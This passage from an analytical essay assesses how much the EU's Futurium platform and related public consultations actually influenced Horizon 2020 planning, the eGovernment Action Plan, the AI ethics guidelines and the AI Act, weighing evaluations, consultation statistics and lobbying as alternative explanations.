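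The forum remains informal. One 2026 post on Futurium is about using an algorithm with an electrolyser (a device that makes hydrogen from water) at a research facility in Valladolid. In another, the writer accuses the EU of spending the decade "perfecting the art of the digital whistle". EFFRA's *Apply AI Summit to Showcase Europe's Vision for AI Adoption* (2026) announced a summit on 17 November 2026, in Brussels and online, to mark the strategy's first anniversary.

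### Where the Commission now consults on AI rules

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission has since been writing guidelines on how to apply it. It has consulted the public on several of these, but at least one major consultation took place outside Futurium.

That consultation, in 2026, was about which AI systems count as "high-risk" and therefore face stricter rules. *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) is the form as completed by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association. The form's privacy statement is on EUSurvey, the Commission's separate survey tool, so the consultation almost certainly ran there. An earlier consultation on the same subject, in June and July 2025, probably did too. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission launches public consultation on high-risk AI systems* describes a questionnaire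 in five sections but does not name the tool. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* reports another consultation in 2026, also without naming the tool.

The 2026 form was much more rigid than the format of the 2019 submissions. Respondents chose the sections that interested them, gave the number of the paragraph they wanted to change and explained why, often in no more than 500 or 1,500 characters, which would have been too short for the European Humanist Federation's essay on the risks and benefits of AI. BSA used the form to make precise requests, such as asking the Commission not to class standard cybersecurity tools as high-risk. The form was available only in English, whereas the Commission's page for the 2018 draft offers summaries in 23 languages.

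The deadline seems to have moved again. According to the form, the consultation was open for five weeks from 19 May 2026, which would be until 23 June, but the listed closing date is 23 July. BSA submitted its answers on 15 July, so the later date was correct. The Commission probably added a month without updating the "five weeks".

A fixed questionnaire is easier to analyse. Malta's data protection authority describes a report by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, for the Commission's AI Office (IDPC, 2025). The report analyses the answers to all 88 questions in two consultations, on the definition of an AI system and on prohibited uses. Responses to the 2019 consultation do not seem to have been analysed as thoroughly.

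Accordino had meant Futurium to be a less rigid alternative to official surveys, but the Commission has gone back to such surveys for its detailed questions about the AI Act. This is only a partial change from 2019, when people also submitted formal comments on the ethics guidelines through a web form. But that form was on the same site as a forum where people could debate the draft with each other and with the experts writing it.

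## What the evidence says about Futurium's influence

To assess Futurium's influence, it helps to ask separately whether officials read the contributions, whether a text then changed, and whether the contributions caused the change. Suppose a charity posts on Futurium that a draft policy should mention disabled people, and the final version does. Comparing the two versions shows that the text changed but not why, since a minister might have asked for the same thing. Dated internal drafts, a written reply with reasons, or an idea so unusual that it could hardly have come from anywhere else would be better evidence that a contribution caused the change.

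### Digital Futures and Horizon 2020

In the Digital Futures final report, the European Commission claims that DG CONNECT staff used the project's eleven themes as "one of the inputs" to briefs for the 2015–2019 commissioners. It also claims that the project contributed to the planning of Horizon 2020 for 2016–18 and to ESPAS, a joint foresight project of the EU institutions.

The first claim is plausible but hard to check, because such briefs are internal. Futurium's developer said in an interview that a summary of the results went into the briefing for the new vice-president and the commissioner responsible for digital technologies, but did not say what they did with it.

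Some documentary evidence supports the claim about Horizon 2020. The European Commission's *Strategic approach for Horizon 2020*, a background paper for the groups advising on the 2016–2017 work programme, calls Futurium a "recent experiment" and lists several of its themes. It also repeats phrases from Futurium's text, including "zillions of smart objects" sharing "zettabytes of data every day". Futurium's slogan "The matrix is no longer fiction!" becomes a vision that is "no longer fully fictional" in the paper.

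So someone read the Futurium material and used it in another document, but the borrowed sentences closely match the officials' own summary of the project, and there is no sign that a member of the public wrote them. They also had little visible effect on the paper's advice. Its eight "strategic factors" came from a review of foresight literature and a workshop with 28 experts, and none of its seven closing recommendations mentions Futurium. One recommendation is to use automation and citizen science to make up for a shortage of scientists. The Digital Futures team had written about both, but many other people were discussing them at the time.

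The Digital Futures team selected Futurium entries for their relevance to Horizon 2020, so the site's themes would somewhat resemble the programme even if its planners had never visited the site.

The evidence that Futurium influenced ESPAS is weaker. The planning paper describes both on the same page but does not connect them, so the only evidence of a link is the Commission's own claim.

RAND Europe's *Foresight and Optimisation in Horizon 2020*, a study of what digital research the EU should fund, may also show Futurium's influence. Its ten subject areas came from a crowdsourcing exercise that the Commission's "Digital Foresight team" ran in 2014, just after Digital Futures officially ended. RAND Europe does not name Futurium, but "New economic models" appears on both lists, and RAND's areas on learning, on art and science, and on the singularity (AI overtaking human intelligence) closely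 resemble some of the eleven themes. RAND's area on digital agriculture has no close match among those themes, and their global peace theme is missing from RAND's list. The 2014 exercise looks like a follow-up to Digital Futures rather than part of it.

If it was a follow-up, contributors had a real but limited role. They supplied the subjects, and RAND's researchers then analysed trends, wrote four scenarios and drew up principles for funding. One principle was that research on a technology should incorporate its social and legal implications. RAND does not identify any funding decision that followed.

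The developer also argued that subjects such as very long lives and robots taking jobs had since become "hot topics". This may show that the participants had good judgement, but a forecast can come true without influencing anyone. The developer saw renewed interest in foresight across the Commission, but conceded that this was "not measurable".

### The European Parliament's study

The main outside assessment is STOA's *Prospects for e-democracy in Europe* (2018), which research institutes wrote for the European Parliament's panel on science and technology. The institutes compared 22 digital tools for participation, from petition sites to online voting in Estonia, using documents and 45 interviews with organisers and researchers.

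The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for patterns in a set of cases too small for ordinary statistics. They gave each tool a 1 or a 0 on a list of conditions, such as whether participants received feedback, and on two outcomes, whether the tool actually affected final decisions and whether it actually affected the political agenda. They then grouped tools with identical scores and looked for conditions that all the successful ones shared.

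Futurium scored 1 on both. The table shows its scores on the six conditions for an impact on decisions.

| Condition | Score | Evidence on Futurium |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a formal decision process | 1 | Links to ESPAS, Horizon 2020 and an action plan on e-government |
| Sustainability | 1 | DG CONNECT kept the tool and improved it |
| Effective mobilisation | 0 | Few people outside the usual circles knew of it |
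| Clear process and goals | 0 | Digital Futures did not make clear who would decide what |
| Feedback to participants | 1 | Every Digital Futures participant got the final report by email |
| Voting to consult or decide | 0 | Members rated futures, but no known decision followed from the ratings |

All twelve tools that scored 1 for impact on decisions were linked to a formal decision process, so the researchers concluded that such a link was necessary. It was not enough on its own, though. The Dutch government's online consultations also had one, but officials often collected public comments when a bill was almost finished and they had little room to change it.

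The researchers count twelve tools as successful in influencing final decisions but name only eleven in the text, leaving out Futurium. The omission is probably a slip, since Futurium appears in the table, but its score is hard to justify. The main test was whether most of the participants' input had "recognisably" entered a decision or policy document, although a substantive or repeated impact could also count. Digital Futures had set its policy ideas aside, and the e-government project had not yet held its first decision meeting. The researchers describe Futurium as "more of an agenda setting tool". Its score of 1 for agenda-setting is easier to defend, because the themes reached at least one planning paper.

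The comparison also cannot show what made Futurium work, if it did, because there was no other tool with the same combination of scores to compare it with. Before entering Futurium in the table, the researchers had to decide whether it had made an impact. They relied heavily on the Commission's final report and on interviews with two insiders, the developer and the manager of the e-government project.

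Rose and colleagues returned to the case in 2020, in a chapter on Futurium and three other EU tools. They are more cautious there, writing that the tools' impact on policy "leaves much to be desired". The chapter draws on the same two interviews about Futurium and some newer observations from the website, so it is not independent confirmation. The manager found the site unattractive and poorly explained, and the developer admitted that the team had not been "experts in engagement". But both interviewees worked on the tool, and nobody seems to have interviewed the people who were supposed to use the results, such as the commissioners' advisers or the planners of Horizon 2020.

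### eGovernment4EU

The e-government project should have been the easiest place to trace a public proposal to a decision. The Commission launched it on Futurium in June 2016 as eGovernment4EU, to collect proposals for the EU's eGovernment Action Plan 2016–2020, to which officials could add actions at any time. By the end of 2016, about 230 people had subscribed and about 50 had contributed.

The procedure was clear, at least on paper:

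1. A member described a need or proposed a solution, and others could comment or add evidence.
2. Every six months, a steering board of Commission staff and representatives of national governments would assess the proposals.
3. The Commission would add the actions it accepted to the plan.
4. Members would learn of the decisions through the platform, where a dashboard listed each action's owner, status and due date.

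A flowchart on the landing page explained all this. According to STOA, no other project on Futurium had one at the time.

The board saw the first ideas in February 2017. In a blog post, the organisers reported that members had proposed more than 30 ideas in the first cycle and that "four themes were picked up for further developments". In May 2017 the Commission added new actions to the plan, but Rose and colleagues could not tell from the website whether any of these had started as ideas on the platform.

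The board received a second set of ideas in February 2018 and agreed to look further into four themes, including digital skills for civil servants and the "once only" principle, under which people give the authorities the same information only once. When Rose and colleagues checked later that year, no further action seemed to have followed. The last discussion post was from September 2017, and nobody had updated the dashboard since May 2017.

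Officials clearly read the ideas, and the plan changed, but the link between the two is undocumented. The plan could have documented it by naming the proposal behind each new action. The organisers had promised roughly this kind of feedback, and the European Parliament's researchers had counted that promise in Futurium's favour.

Digital4Science, a larger project on Futurium, had over 2,400 participants. Its consultation on mathematics drew 179 comments, which were meant to inform the Horizon 2020 work programme for 2018–20. The developer called them "very substantive". The e-government manager thought the project did well partly because the Commission already consulted researchers when preparing such programmes, and researchers were used to giving their views in English. Neither evaluation identifies any part of the work programme that changed because of the consultation.

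### Did the Alliance steer the expert group?

Rugani, a legal scholar at the University of Pisa, makes the strongest claim about Futurium's influence on AI policy. Rugani writes that the European AI Alliance "literally steered the work" of the Commission's expert group, before and after the group adopted its ethics guidelines.

The footnote to this sentence cites the European Commission's own page about the Alliance, which gives steering the group as the Alliance's purpose but doesn't report whether the Alliance did so. Further down, the page describes the group's work as "a mix of expert input and community driven feedback", which is a more modest claim and probably a more accurate one.

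Rugani's other evidence is mainly the changes the experts made to their draft after the consultation. Rugani also cites another scholar, Renda, for the view that the consultation made the experts more ambitious. But most of the facts in the argument come from official web pages and documents, and the Commission has an interest in presenting its consultation as a success.

Smuha's account is better evidence, even though Smuha coordinated the group, because it links particular changes to respondents' complaints and others can check it against the published comments. It supports the view that the public helped revise the guidelines. The experts had already settled on trustworthy AI, and on most of the requirements for it, before anyone outside the group could comment, so "steered" overstates the public's role in setting the direction.

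### The White Paper and the AI Act

The guidelines were voluntary. The Commission's next large consultation on AI concerned binding rules, so any influence there would matter more. It ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020 and covered the White Paper on AI, which set out options for regulation.

The official total for the consultation on the White Paper on AI is 1,215 contributions. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) gives over 1,250, including position papers sent separately, so the gap may come from how staff counted those papers. The European Commission says the contributions arrived through "the online questionnaire and communication channels of the AI Alliance", without giving a number for each. Rugani repeats the phrase and concludes that the Alliance "played once more a crucial function".

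Probably only a small share of the 1,215 contributions to the Commission's consultation came through Futurium. The reply from ACT (2020), a trade association for app developers, is a printout from EUSurvey, not Futurium. The copy of the questionnaire from AmCham EU (2020), which represents American companies in Europe, mentions a button at the end for uploading documents, so respondents could submit even a long position paper without going through the Alliance. Unless the Commission publishes a breakdown, the contributions are evidence about the consultation as a whole and provide very little evidence about Futurium.

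The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. To help assess whether the consultation as a whole made a difference, the table compares its main results, as Rugani reports them, with the proposal.

| Subject | Replies in 2020 | Proposal of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Need for new rules | 42% wanted a new framework, 33% thought existing law might need changes, 3% found it fully sufficient | A new regulation |
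| New duties only for high-risk AI | 43% in favour, 31% doubtful | The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI |
| Remote biometric identification in public places | 28% wanted a ban, 29% wanted specific EU rules or guidance first, 20% wanted more conditions | A ban on real-time use by police, with exceptions |
| Enforcement | 62% wanted checks both before and after a system goes on the market | Assessment of high-risk systems before they go on the market |

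(Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces.)

The Commission's later policy matches the responses well, but the Commission wrote the questions, and respondents mostly chose among options its staff had drafted. It had also already argued in the White Paper that binding rules would build trust. Opinion on biometric identification was so divided that almost any restriction would have matched someone's answer.

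The Commission had not yet made a final decision, however. *Commission*, a summary of the results in the legal journal eucrim, reports that officials were still considering four options, from a voluntary approach to binding requirements. Only 3% of respondents were content with existing law, which must have made it harder to argue for doing nothing. The consultation therefore most likely strengthened a plan that the Commission already favoured.

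In the memorandum that accompanied the proposal, the Commission credits the consultation in general terms. It writes that a large majority saw gaps in the law or a need for new legislation, which fits the 42% and the 33%, and that most respondents favoured a risk-based approach over rules for all AI. Only 43% supported limiting new duties to high-risk AI, but respondents could favour a risk-based approach and still want some duties for other systems.

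The memorandum also contains the best argument that Futurium had an indirect influence. In it, the Commission says the requirements for high-risk AI derive from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested. Rugani concludes that these rules are, in a broad sense, an outcome of public participation.

This is partly true, but most of the requirements predated the public's comments. The main later addition was societal and environmental well-being, which the Commission did not make binding for high-risk AI. Its proposal left environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct. Most of what passed from the guidelines into the binding rules was therefore the experts' work.

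### Other explanations

Some of the changes to the guidelines could have come from the experts' own disputes, for example over the principle of "do good", rather than from the public.

National governments had more direct ways to influence the proposal. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) collects in a single table the comments that 17 member states sent on the first 29 articles and four annexes of the Commission's proposal. The Council marked the document for limited circulation and opened part of it to the public in January 2022. Governments also vote on EU laws in the Council, so their comments carry more weight than posts on Futurium.

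The public could also comment on the proposal itself. *European Commission Outlines Proposed Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Kirk, Righini and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Commission had received 304 pieces of feedback when the comment period closed on 6 August 2021. The Council and the European Parliament then negotiated changes to the text, so the law that entered into force in 2024 is even further removed from what people wrote in 2020.

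Lobbying is harder to separate from consultation, because the same organisations do both. AmCham EU and ACT exist partly to influence policy, and both took part in the White Paper consultation. CIPL, a think tank with corporate members, cited its own earlier recommendations for a risk-based approach in its response to the draft AI Act (CIPL, 2021). If an organisation asks for the same thing in a survey, a paper and a meeting, and the Commission then does it, outsiders cannot tell which request worked, and the officials themselves may not know.

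### Whose views reached the Commission

Even where the public did have influence, it matters who took part. Rugani quotes a breakdown of participants in the White Paper consultation from the memorandum to the AI Act proposal. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

| Respondents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
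| Civil society | 160 | 13% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Others | 72 | 6% |

Individuals were the largest group, which is better than one might expect for a technical subject. But they chose to take part, so the 42% who wanted new rules, about 510 respondents, were people interested in AI policy, not a representative sample of Europeans. Among organisations, businesses were by far the largest group. Civil society's 160 respondents included 22 trade unions and only nine consumer organisations.

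Less is known about who takes part on Futurium itself. The manager of eGovernment4EU estimated that a third of its subscribers came from public administrations, a third from businesses and associations, and a third were ordinary citizens. About 50 people contributed, so 16 or 17 of them would have been ordinary citizens if contributors resembled subscribers as a whole. The researchers suggest that turnout was low partly because all the information on the project was in English.

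The two evaluations contradict each other about whom the later projects attracted as a group. STOA's 2018 evaluation reports "more the usual stakeholders", such as experts whom the Commission already consulted. In the 2020 chapter, Rose and colleagues write "more than the usual stakeholders", which means nearly the opposite. The 2018 wording must be right, because that evaluation also quotes the developer calling the new participants "more traditional" than those of Digital Futures. The extra "than" is probably a typing error, but someone who read only the chapter would think that Futurium had broadened its public when it had narrowed it.

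For the AI Alliance, the Commission could produce a table like the one above from the membership forms, without any new research.
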